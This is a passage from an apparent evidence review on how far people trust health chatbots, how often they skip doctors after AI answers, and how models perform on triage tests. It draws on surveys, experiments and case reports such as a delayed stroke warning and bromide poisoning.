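A Saudi survey found a much smaller gap between users and non-users. *Comparing Perceptions of ChatGPT Use in Health Attitude Contexts* (Al Suwaidan, Althumairi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 194 ChatGPT users and 61 non-users who had heard of it, between November 2023 and February 2024. About 25% of users agreed that they appreciated the accuracy and reliability of its health information, and 18% of non-users were confident that the information was reliable. Roughly 45% of each group disagreed. The researchers recruited participants through universities and social media. With so few non-users, the true gap could be zero or more than twice as large. The survey counted anyone who had used ChatGPT as a user, and 70% of these users said they did not often use it for health information. KFF compared people who had chosen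 AI for a health question with everyone else, which would produce a larger gap if trust influences that choice.

Other studies differ on whether more experienced users trust chatbots more. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of 115 students, found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less. But in the experiment by Denecke and Gabarron, people who had never used a chatbot for medical advice trusted the replies about 0.25 points more than those who had, a difference that could be due to chance. Inaccurate advice lowered trust by about 2 points.

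How much people depend on AI may matter more than whether they have used it. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed 338 students a hospital's discharge instructions beside a version written by GPT-4o. For half the students, the GPT-4o version contained three deliberate errors in important medical details. On average, students trusted the correct version more, but each extra point on a five-point scale of dependency on AI reduced the gap in trust between the correct and incorrect versions by about 0.4 points. More dependent students put more trust in the incorrect version but not in the correct one. In a second experiment with 563 online participants, more dependent people also distinguished less between the two versions.

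Everyone in these experiments had the original text beside the AI's version, so they could have found the errors by comparing the two. Using AI may have made dependent people less careful, or less careful readers may come to depend on it. Ahmed and colleagues measured dependency with a questionnaire and did not change how much anyone used AI, so they could not tell which came first.

### How people describe trust over time

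People who use chatbots regularly often say their trust has grown. Goel, Mott and Ford (2026), in *The Labor of Storytelling*, interviewed 21 US adults with chronic illnesses, mostly about using AI to explain their condition to doctors, employers and relatives. Participants said they built trust through repeated use by judging earlier answers, looking at sources and comparing models. One woman recorded her symptoms in ChatGPT on bad days, so when a doctor asked how she had been, she could look back and see that her blood pressure had been high for a week.

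This trust became personal for some participants. One called the AI a "very good listening doctor", while others continued to treat it as a tool. Goel and colleagues also found that people did much of their checking early, then settled on a view of what the system could do. This saves effort, but they may miss later mistakes.

Adolescents gave similar accounts in *From Efficiency to Meaning* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026). In seven workshops in the summer of 2025, 23 people aged 14 to 17 imagined that their mother had coeliac disease and asked ChatGPT about it. Some said they trusted it because they had seen it improve over years of use, and one said he "fully trusts it". Others trusted it because they checked its answers by searching Google or asking ChatGPT for its sources. A search can expose a mistake, but asking for sources helps only if the person opens them. Participants also trusted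 it more because they did not think coeliac disease was very severe. Many would still have wanted a doctor to confirm a diagnosis.

Participants described their trust from memory in a single interview or workshop, and people who had lost trust and stopped using chatbots had less reason to take part. The participants' accounts show how they explain their trust, but not how much it changed.

### Few studies follow people over time

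Researchers have rarely measured trust in chatbots' health answers over weeks or months. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) calls for studies of how repeated use and software updates change trust, and *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) reports too little long-term research on AI and mental health.

The few experiments with several sessions mostly measure something other than trust in health answers. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, about 50 people had friendly conversations with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their trust in chatbots afterwards averaged 3.30, almost the same as the 3.25 they reported after keeping a journal instead. They did find the technology much more empathetic, so feeling understood by a chatbot doesn't necessarily lead people to trust it more. A larger experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes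 human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), followed 1,400 US adults, most of whom had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. It measured whether they came to prefer AI to people for personal advice, not whether they trusted its medical answers.

Trust can rise within a single session. *Authorship Drift* (2026) found that people writing with a language model trusted it 0.11 points more, on a seven-point scale, with each exchange. Nine exchanges at that rate would add about one point, though the increase might not continue or carry over to the next day. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians who trusted one recommendation also tended to trust the next. The first recommendation may have affected their trust in the next, or some clinicians may give high ratings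 to everything.

### What happens when nobody corrects the chatbot

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether people learn from experience. US psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and for a wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

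Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. Both experiments ended with a question the student had been unsure about. A third experiment randomly assigned students to get this feedback or not, and ended with a question they had answered correctly and with great confidence. The table shows how many students adopted the model's answer in the final conversation.

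| Final question | Feedback after each conversation | Model previously always right | Model previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. In the second experiment, students rated the always-wrong model slightly less accurate than the always-right one, but followed it just as often. A model that had been right half the time persuaded 88%.

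Feedback helped a great deal, but 61% of unsure students still followed a model they had just seen make four mistakes in a row. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high without having to be earned, then falls when people see errors. In the second experiment, students followed the model about as often at the beginning as at the end. But with feedback, agreement with the always-right model rose from 80% to 95% over the first four conversations, so confirmed successes may also add some trust, although the groups were small.

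The participants were students answering reasoning questions, and the model was deliberately trying to persuade them. A health chatbot is usually right, which makes its occasional mistakes harder to notice. Patients can be more motivated than students, but motivation can't replace missing feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin in which people who got little feedback relied on rules of thumb, and so accepted some wrong advice and rejected some right advice.

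### Why recovery is poor feedback

Most minor complaints pass whatever the advice, so people who follow a chatbot's health advice learn little about its accuracy from whether they recover. Suppose 90% of these complaints clear up within two weeks regardless of treatment, and a chatbot gives the wrong answer for 20 out of 100. Its users would recover in that time after about 18 of the 20 wrong answers and 72 of the 80 right ones, which is 90% in both cases.

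Some results arrive too late, or have too many possible causes, to show whether a chatbot's advice helped. Someone who changes their diet on that advice may not have a cholesterol test for months, and by then they may also have lost weight or started a new medicine.

A chatbot's false alarms are easier to discover than its false reassurances. If it wrongly sends someone to hospital, a doctor will probably correct the mistake the same day, but someone it wrongly reassures may recover anyway and never find out. A regular user could therefore conclude that the chatbot is too cautious, even if its more dangerous fault is false reassurance.

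### What 30 uses without an error can prove

Even perfect feedback would teach people slowly. If a chatbot is wrong with probability *e* each time, independently of its other answers, the chance of *n* answers without an error is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 30 answers, this gives:

| True error rate | Chance of 30 answers without an error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

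Statisticians often rule out an error rate if it would produce a record with no errors less than 5% of the time. If *e* is the error rate and *n* is the number of uses, setting (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *e* of about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After 30 uses without an error, the limit is 3/30, or 10%. The chatbot's true error rate may be much lower, but 30 uses are too few to show that.

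The calculation assumes that the user notices every error. If they notice only a share *s* of errors, the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *s*). Someone who notices one error in five could get 30 answers that all seem correct from a chatbot that is wrong almost half the time.

It also assumes that the next question resembles the earlier ones. Thirty good answers about colds and rashes are little evidence that an answer about chest pain will be right. In the invented case of the sudden headache, a second opinion was worthwhile unless the chatbot was wrong less than once in 2,900 such answers. By the rule of three, a person would need about 8,700 correct answers about such headaches to establish an error rate that low from experience. Nobody has that many, so evidence about rare emergencies has to come from tests on large numbers of cases.

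Goel and colleagues warn that companies update their models with little notice, so users may keep trusting a chatbot because of a version that has since been replaced. Newer models usually answer health questions better, but an update can introduce mistakes that a user's experience with the earlier version doesn't reveal.

### Asking the same question again

A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Most people see only one of the possible answers. Two participants in the UK trial got opposite advice about nearly identical symptoms, and each saw only their own answer. Asking again can reveal that an answer varies.

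In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to differences between an AI's answers. They asked 252 people in the United States and the United Kingdom which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages based on answers from GPT-3.5. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, while others named Germany. Participants then answered questions about what they had read and rated the AI's ability.

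People rated the AI as less capable when its passages disagreed. But reading two conflicting passages improved their understanding, once the researchers controlled for how many passages were correct. Several people said the conflict made them stop and read more carefully. Three conflicting passages brought no clear improvement, and some people followed the majority.

The experiment also shows how often people gave up their own answer for the AI's:

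| | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. In the earlier notation, *h* and *f* fell together, so people became more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The groups were small, and because the final question was part of a reading test, some people may have reported what the passages said instead of what they believed.

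*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found a similar drop in reliance. Participants gave the same answer as the model 75% of the time overall, but only 62% of the time when its response was inconsistent.

People don't always see disagreement among a chatbot's answers as a warning. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman showed each of 19 people at a university a single answer from GPT-4 and, separately, two sets of ten answers to the same question. The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, though the study could have detected only a large effect. In interviews, some participants said similar answers made the model seem reliable, but one thought differing answers about who invented the lightbulb showed how much the model knew.

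Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. One puzzle in the paper asks which of three women has an elder brother. The clues point to Clarissa, the youngest in her family, but eight of the ten printed answers begin by naming Keira, the oldest in hers. Anyone who asked several times and took the most common answer would probably have been wrong. Asking a chatbot again can expose a random mistake, but it proves little if the same fault causes the same mistake each time.

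### Meeting the same claim in several places

People also tend to believe a claim more if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) traces it to a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues, in which students rated 60 statements in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once, and over time students rated the repeated ones as more likely to be true. Later research found that seeing a claim even once before can make it seem more accurate, and that people are more willing to share claims they have already seen.

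The usual explanation is that people find familiar statements easier to process and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Repetition can also make people like something more or consider it more important, and most studies have not checked whether the effect is specific to judgments of truth.

Health searches offer many chances for this effect to occur, although these experiments did not test chatbots. A person with a swollen calf might read in an AI summary that the cause is probably a strain, find the same explanation on the health website the summary cites, and then get it from a chatbot that has searched the same site. By then, the explanation will feel familiar and seem to come from three sources, although all three may depend on one web page.

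## When do people act on one chatbot answer without consulting anyone?

Someone who reads in several places that a swollen calf is probably a strain may decide they have nothing left to ask a doctor. In US surveys, about four in ten people who use AI for physical health questions don't follow up with a professional, and about one in seven recent users have skipped a visit because of an AI answer. The surveys don't show how many of these people needed care.

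### How many users later see a professional

In a KFF poll from February and March 2026, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health in the past year had later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Of those who had used it for mental health, 42% had followed up with a mental health professional.

| | Physical health | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| All adults who used AI | 29% | 16% |
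| All adults who used AI and did not follow up | about 12% | about 9% |
| Share of users who did not follow up | about 42% | about 58% |
| Adults aged 18 to 29 who used AI | 36% | 28% |
| Adults aged 18 to 29 who used AI and did not follow up | 21% | 16% |
| Share of users aged 18 to 29 who did not follow up | about 58% | about 57% |

Young users were less likely than other users to see a doctor about a physical problem after asking AI. They followed up on mental health questions about as often as users in general, but more of them had asked AI about mental health. These comparisons are rough because the margin of error was 6 percentage points for all users who asked about physical health and 8 points for all who asked about mental health, and it would be wider for young users alone.

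The way people use AI for mental health may partly explain why fewer follow up. Among all adults, 11% had asked it for advice or coping skills, and 9% had talked through personal concerns with it as they might with a companion. Neither use naturally leads to an appointment. Some people may also have had no therapist to see. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to use AI for mental health (30% vs. 14%), but about equally likely to use it for physical health. Uninsured adults tend to be younger, which could account for some of that difference.

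People were acting on online answers alone long before chatbots. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) cites a 2013 survey in which 35% of US respondents had used the internet to diagnose a condition, and 35% of those had not confirmed the diagnosis with a clinician. That is about 12% of all respondents, the same as the share of adults in KFF's poll who used AI for physical health and didn't follow up. The match is partly a coincidence, because the older survey asked only about diagnosis. KFF published no matching figure for search engines, so its poll can't show whether chatbot users are more likely to stop at the first answer.

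In KFF's June 2026 report, 36% of people who use social media for health check with a professional at least most of the time. This follow-up figure is lower, but it doesn't apply to AI users.

### Why a missing appointment may not matter

Many health questions don't need a doctor. Someone who asks which foods contain iron, for example, usually loses nothing by not making an appointment. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports on a survey of 5,660 US adults that the polling company Gallup and the non-profit West Health ran between October and December 2025. Of those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise and 58% about physical symptoms.

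Other users have already seen a clinician before they turn to AI. In the same survey, 56% of recent users said they used AI to do their own research after a doctor's visit. Those who didn't go back to the doctor may be counted as not following up.

The 42% who told KFF they didn't follow up may include people who ignored the chatbot's advice. Someone who distrusted the advice and did nothing would give the same reply as someone who followed it exactly, so the number who relied on the chatbot is unknown.

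The 58% who did follow up weren't necessarily safe either. Some had probably planned the visit before they asked the chatbot. Others may have waited too long, since a person with a sudden, severe headache who saw a doctor a week later would still count as having followed up. The published results also don't show whether people told the doctor about the chatbot's answer, which the doctor would need to know to correct it.

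### Visits that people skipped

West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the wording of a more direct question, whether there had been a time when the person did not see "a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen" because of information or advice from AI. Fourteen percent of recent users said yes. The wording excludes people who never meant to see anyone and those who stayed away only because of the price. But respondents had to know what they would have done without the AI's answer, which is hard to judge even a few weeks later.

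Raynes and Maese estimate that the 14% represents about 14 million US adults. That implies around 100 million recent users, but West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that just over 66 million have ever used AI for health information or advice. Gallup may have asked a broader group about skipped visits, since 2,407 of the 5,660 participants answered that question. The percentage is therefore safer to quote than the projection.

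West Health also states that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". This figure is probably the share who answered no when asked if they had skipped a visit. If so, it includes people who had no reason to see a provider and didn't, and it can't be compared with KFF's 58%.

Most people who skipped a visit did not strongly trust AI health information. Among recent users, 33% trusted its accuracy (4% strongly), 33% were neutral and 34% distrusted it. Even if everyone with strong trust had skipped a visit, they would make up less than a third of those who did. People may need only moderate trust to skip a visit they were already reluctant to make.

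According to Patient Safety Learning, one in seven UK adults in the King's College London survey had used a chatbot instead of a health service, and about a fifth of those users decided against seeking a consultation because of something it had told them. That is roughly 3% of all adults surveyed. A similar share of the chatbot users said it had not encouraged them to seek a professional opinion.

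The UK figures suggest that the chatbot's answer often didn't determine whether people sought a consultation. All of these people had used a chatbot instead of a health service, but only about one in five said its answer had put them off a consultation. Many of the others had probably decided against contacting a doctor before they asked the chatbot, though some may have made an appointment later.

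### What a survey would need to ask

A skipped visit is harmful only if the person needed care and the delay made them worse. Suppose 1,000 people used AI for health last month and 140 of them, matching Gallup's 14%, skipped a visit because of it. If the delay harmed one in 50 of them, about 3 people came to harm, and if it harmed one in five, 28 did. The 14% figure is consistent with both outcomes.

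To narrow that range, researchers would need to ask each person what the problem was, whether a clinician had already looked at it, what the chatbot advised, and what the person had planned to do before asking the chatbot. Clinicians who hadn't seen the chatbot's answer could then judge from the symptoms how soon the person should have sought care. The researchers would also have to contact people again after several months, or check their medical records, to find late diagnoses and decide whether earlier treatment would have helped.

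Even a survey of recent users would miss people who had died or were too ill to answer. Detecting rare harms would also require a very large survey. If 3 in 1,000 recent users came to harm, a sample of 2,407 would include about seven of them.

A fair count would also include benefits. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 22% of recent users said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, while 11% said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. All three figures depend on users' own judgement. Some of the tests they avoided may have been necessary, and the 11% leaves out unsafe advice that sounded reasonable.

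### Checking with other sources

People who don't see a doctor may still check an answer elsewhere. In a May 2024 survey, Yun and Bickmore asked 297 people from several countries, recruited through Prolific, what they had done over the past year with health information from each online source they used.

| Source | Cross-checked the information | Followed the information or advice |
|---|---|---|
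| Search engines | 144 of 291 (49%) | 184 of 291 (63%) |
| Health websites | 63 of 203 (31%) | 132 of 203 (65%) |
| Social media | 43 of 119 (36%) | 59 of 119 (50%) |
| Chatbots | 12 of 63 (19%) | 30 of 63 (48%) |

Chatbot users were less likely than search engine users to check the information, but also less likely to follow it. Some may not have checked the advice because they didn't intend to use it. People also used the two tools for different questions. Only 54% had used a chatbot to look up a condition or symptoms, compared with 85% who had used a search engine for this. People who search every week also have more chances in a year to check something than people who tried a chatbot twice.

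The risk lies in following advice without checking it, and Yun and Bickmore didn't report how many people did that. Their totals imply that between 29% and 48% of chatbot users did. Of the 63 chatbot users, 30 followed the advice and 12 checked it. If all 12 who checked also followed the advice, 18 people followed it unchecked. If none of the 12 followed it, all 30 did so unchecked. The same reasoning gives 14% to 51% for search engines, so the survey can't show which source people more often follow unchecked.

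People also checked chatbots and search engines differently. Of the 132 answers describing how participants had checked information from search engines, 40 named a health professional. None of the 16 answers about chatbots did, though about five would have at the same rate. They mentioned Google results, medical websites, books and papers, and one podcast. The numbers are small, and some people may have seen a doctor without thinking of it as a check on the chatbot. Still, the answers suggest that people mostly check chatbots by reading other sources.

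Mayerhofer and colleagues compared a chatbot with a search engine and recorded how people checked answers. Each of the 22 participants answered four health questions, for a total of 88 sessions. People who switched from the search engine to the chatbot usually did so because they couldn't find what they wanted. The chatbot always gave an answer, so people who switched from it to the search engine mostly wanted to verify that answer.

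Participants used only the chatbot in 17 sessions, and tried to verify its answer in only one of them. That person asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim, and ended up with the right answer. In 16 of the 26 sessions with search alone, participants at least looked at where the information came from. Part of this difference was due to the experiment's design, because the chatbot gave no sources. One participant was slightly bothered by the lack of sources and couldn't tell whether the answer was true, but would still "trust 100%" what the chatbot said.

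People who used only the chatbot were more confident before they searched. They rated their confidence in their own answer at 3.47 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.2 for those who went on to use both tools, but their first answers were no more likely to be right. Five of the 22 participants used none of the main checking methods on any question.

Checking also did little good in this experiment. Across the 88 sessions, using at least one of these methods had almost no correlation with answering correctly (0.03). People may have checked more on the harder questions, which would hide some of the benefit. But the most common method was glancing at the source, which can't expose a mistake on a page that looks respectable.

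### People who trust chatbots also check them

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) asked 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, how much they agreed that they generally trusted the chatbot's answers and that they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), so a strong or moderate tendency for trusting users to check less is unlikely, at least in this group.

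In all, 67% agreed that they double-checked before acting, and 37% agreed that they generally trusted the answers. Pyae suggests that many frequent users check answers routinely, as they would proofread. One participant usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary information but still always checked.

The survey wasn't about health, and most participants were students, many of them in computing or engineering. They may have learned to check answers because chatbots had given them wrong calculations or invented references, which are easier to discover than wrong health advice.

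Pyae's correlation of 0.01 also depends on five people who gave the same rating to all ten statements, which makes any two statements look more closely related than they are. Without those five, the correlation was −0.12. This is still not statistically significant, but it is close to the −0.13 found by Yun and Bickmore, in whose survey people with more positive attitudes to AI were slightly less likely to cross-check online health information. Both surveys are consistent with a weak tendency for trust to reduce checking, with other factors explaining most of the variation in who checks.

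The 67% who agreed that they double-check in Pyae's study is also much higher than the 19% of chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey who had cross-checked health information. This may be because people can agree that they double-check more easily than they can recall a time when they did, and because Pyae's participants used chatbots far more. People also overstate how often they follow links, so 67% probably overestimates how many actually check.

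### Why people stop at the chatbot

KFF and Gallup both asked people why they had used AI for health. Neither published the reasons separately for people who saw no one afterwards, so we have to infer which reasons also lead people not to see anyone.

| Reason for using AI | KFF, "major reason" | West Health-Gallup, any reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted a quick answer | 65% | 71% |
| Wanted to look things up before deciding on or making a visit | 41% | 59% |
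| Wanted help outside normal hours | not reported | 42% |
| Preferred privacy, or felt embarrassed | 36% | 18% |
| Could not afford a visit | 19% | 14% |
| Had no regular provider, or could not get access to one | 18% | 16% |
| Felt dismissed by a provider in the past | not reported | 21% |
| Thought AI was as reliable as a provider | 18% | not reported |

Speed is the most common reason, but it mainly explains why people ask a chatbot first. Somebody who asks at midnight can still ring a doctor in the morning. Speed leads people to consult no one else only if the answer, right or wrong, satisfies them before the clinic opens.

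Cost and lack of access are different because they remain after the chatbot has answered. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 gave the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. The youngest users were also the least likely to follow up about physical health. Lack of access probably keeps some young people from following up, but they are also healthier on average and may more often have questions that can wait. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% named the cost of a provider. When consultations cost more, it is reasonable to seek fewer of them for minor problems.

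GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* which argues that reliance on chatbots reflects failing access to healthcare more than a preference for the technology. At face value, the surveys only partly support this, since far more people mention speed than cost or access. But speed is partly a matter of access, because a patient who could speak to a nurse within ten minutes would have less need of a quick answer from a chatbot. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 27% didn't want to pay for a visit and 21% didn't have time to make an appointment.

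Some people in the UK use a chatbot instead of seeing a general practitioner, even though seeing one is free. IET's *One in seven turning to AI chatbots for health advice* lists convenience (46%) and curiosity (45%) as the most common reasons, while 25% said they were waiting too long for health services.

Privacy may be a stronger reason for not consulting anyone than its place in the table suggests. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 18% of US adults used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Seeing a doctor would mean having the conversation they had avoided. The same applies to people who felt a provider had dismissed them. These users want privacy from other people rather than data privacy, since 77% of the public told KFF they were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools.

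In KFF's poll, 18% of users said a major reason they use AI is that it is as good as a doctor, and 65% said this was at least a minor reason. Someone who believes this has little cause to ask a clinician the same question. But the belief can't explain why most people who don't follow up fail to do so, unless it also deterred many of those who called it a minor reason.

Uncertainty about whether a problem is serious may matter more. In the UK survey, 39% of those who had used a chatbot instead of a health service weren't sure their concern was serious enough for a general practitioner. They may have no firm view on whether a chatbot is as good as a doctor and only want to avoid wasting an appointment. An answer that a symptom is probably minor gives them a reason not to book an appointment.

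## What goes wrong when people act on a confident but incomplete diagnosis?

Skipping a doctor's appointment over a minor symptom usually does no harm, but it is dangerous when an answer explains a symptom plausibly and leaves out a serious cause. Doctors have described in detail the cases of a man who stayed at home with the warning signs of a stroke and another who poisoned himself with a salt substitute. The chatbot's answer seems to have been mostly true in both cases.

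### A question about double vision

Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, describe a 63-year-old man who came to their Swiss hospital four days after a catheter ablation for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. After the procedure, he had short episodes of double vision. The doctor who had performed it called them harmless after-effects and advised him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back.

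When his symptoms came back, the patient already suspected a stroke but hoped for a milder explanation that would save him a trip for medical care. He asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" The answer was yes. It listed medication, changes in blood pressure and nerve stimulation as possible causes, and advised him to tell his doctor. It also described most such disturbances as temporary.

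He stayed at home, relieved. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. Doctors found numbness and clumsiness in his left hand and diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary loss of blood flow to part of the brain that often comes before a full stroke. Scans showed no new brain damage, and he went home two days later with no lasting symptoms.

The delay began when the man left his suspicion of a stroke out of his description, much as participants in the UK trial left out symptoms. The answer listed several believable causes but not the dangerous one. He accepted it and stopped looking, which doctors call premature closure when they do it themselves. He then spent a day at home, during which he could have had a stroke.

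Saenger and colleagues later asked ChatGPT directly whether the disturbances could be a stroke. This time it said they could and urged the user not to delay seeking care. So ChatGPT gave this warning only when the question mentioned a stroke. Google's chatbot at the time, Bard, did better with the man's original wording. It listed tiny blood clots travelling to the brain among the possible causes and recommended seeing a doctor right away.

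The title of the report puts too much of the blame on ChatGPT. A doctor had reassured the man first, and both the doctor and the chatbot had given him advice that would have led to a medical assessment if he had followed it. But he could not understand parts of the doctors' explanations, and he called the chatbot's answer a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment". The answer's reassurance evidently influenced him more than its instruction to contact his doctor.

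### Bromide in place of salt

The second patient, described in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily for psychiatric care. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the normal upper limit.

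One man had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, but could find advice only on cutting down on sodium, and he decided to remove the chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He at first told his doctors that he took no medicines or supplements, and explained all this only after treatment had begun to work. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after leaving.

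Nobody recovered the conversation, but the man remembered reading that bromide could replace chloride. His doctors think the answer probably referred to some other use, such as cleaning. When they asked GPT-3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account believable, but it doesn't show what he typed or read. The answer might have been different if he had mentioned food.

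If these two men had looked up what they read, they would have confirmed it, because bromide can replace chloride for some uses and visual disturbances do happen after an ablation. Looking up a wrong dose of a medicine reveals the error, but to find what was missing here, the men needed to ask a different question, such as whether bromide is safe to eat or what else can cause double vision.

### Answers that come too early

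Chatbots often give advice before asking for the facts they need. *CARE-Bench* gave 11 models patients' accounts in stages, so the right early response was often a question. It instructed the models to be brief, safe and focused on what to do next. When more information was needed, only 33.5% of responses kept to asking for it. Many recommended a level of care too soon. This often errs on the side of caution, since a doctor can ask the missing questions, but it may also lead to an unnecessary visit.

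In *PatientAgentBench*, the same model often questioned the patient thoroughly in one case and gave premature advice in another. Models also tended to judge symptoms one at a time. Several mild symptoms can together point to a serious illness, which a chatbot may miss if it reassures the person about each one separately.

A chatbot's stated confidence gives little warning of its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to choose a level of urgency for psychiatric cases and rate their confidence. Of the 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including all 23 given when a chatbot recommended too little urgency for an emergency. The messages describing those emergencies contained every fact needed for the right choice, so missing information doesn't explain the errors.

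### The test of ChatGPT Health

Researchers can count a chatbot's errors by testing it on prepared cases, whereas case reports only describe what can happen. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it two days later (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one with findings such as blood tests. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether there were obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had played down or exaggerated the problem, for a total of 960 responses.

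Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case. The table shows the results for the half of the cases that had a single right answer.

| Right level of care | Responses | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% |

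ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency (under-triage) in 33 of the 64 responses about emergencies, each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended too much urgency (over-triage) in 83 of the 128 responses about problems that people could manage at home. Most of those 83 responses recommended an ordinary appointment, and none recommended going to an emergency department.

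The headline under-triage rate of 51.6% is based on only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a separate test of stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, it under-triaged in none of 128 responses. "ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies" is therefore a poor summary, because it recognised textbook emergencies and most of its failures were on one asthma case.

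That case is still worrying. In the version with test results, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing to breathe properly, but gave more weight to reassuring details, such as the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. Seeing the dangerous finding mentioned and explained away may persuade a reader more than not seeing it at all.

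Other people's opinions also influenced the advice. In cases where two levels of care were reasonable, the share of responses that changed level rose from 3.3% to 13.3% with remarks such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. About half of all changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all responses given after such a remark stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable.

The most erratic results involved a banner that links to a US crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood test results. Blood tests don't measure suicide risk, so users could not predict when the banner would fail to appear.

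### Objections and a rerun

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the study's design, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply in their paper that real users would probably describe their symptoms less completely, so errors would be at least as common. Both arguments are reasonable. Follow-up questions could recover missing facts, but only if the chatbot asks them and the person answers well.

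Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the objection with an experiment. They ran the original cases, without the added remarks or obstacles, through six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some messages kept the original wording and others put the same facts in a patient's words. Some asked for one of four lettered options, as the first study had, while others let the model reply freely. Two language models then assigned each free reply to one of the four levels. On the four emergency cases, the rates of under-triage were:

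| | Model chose a letter | Model replied freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

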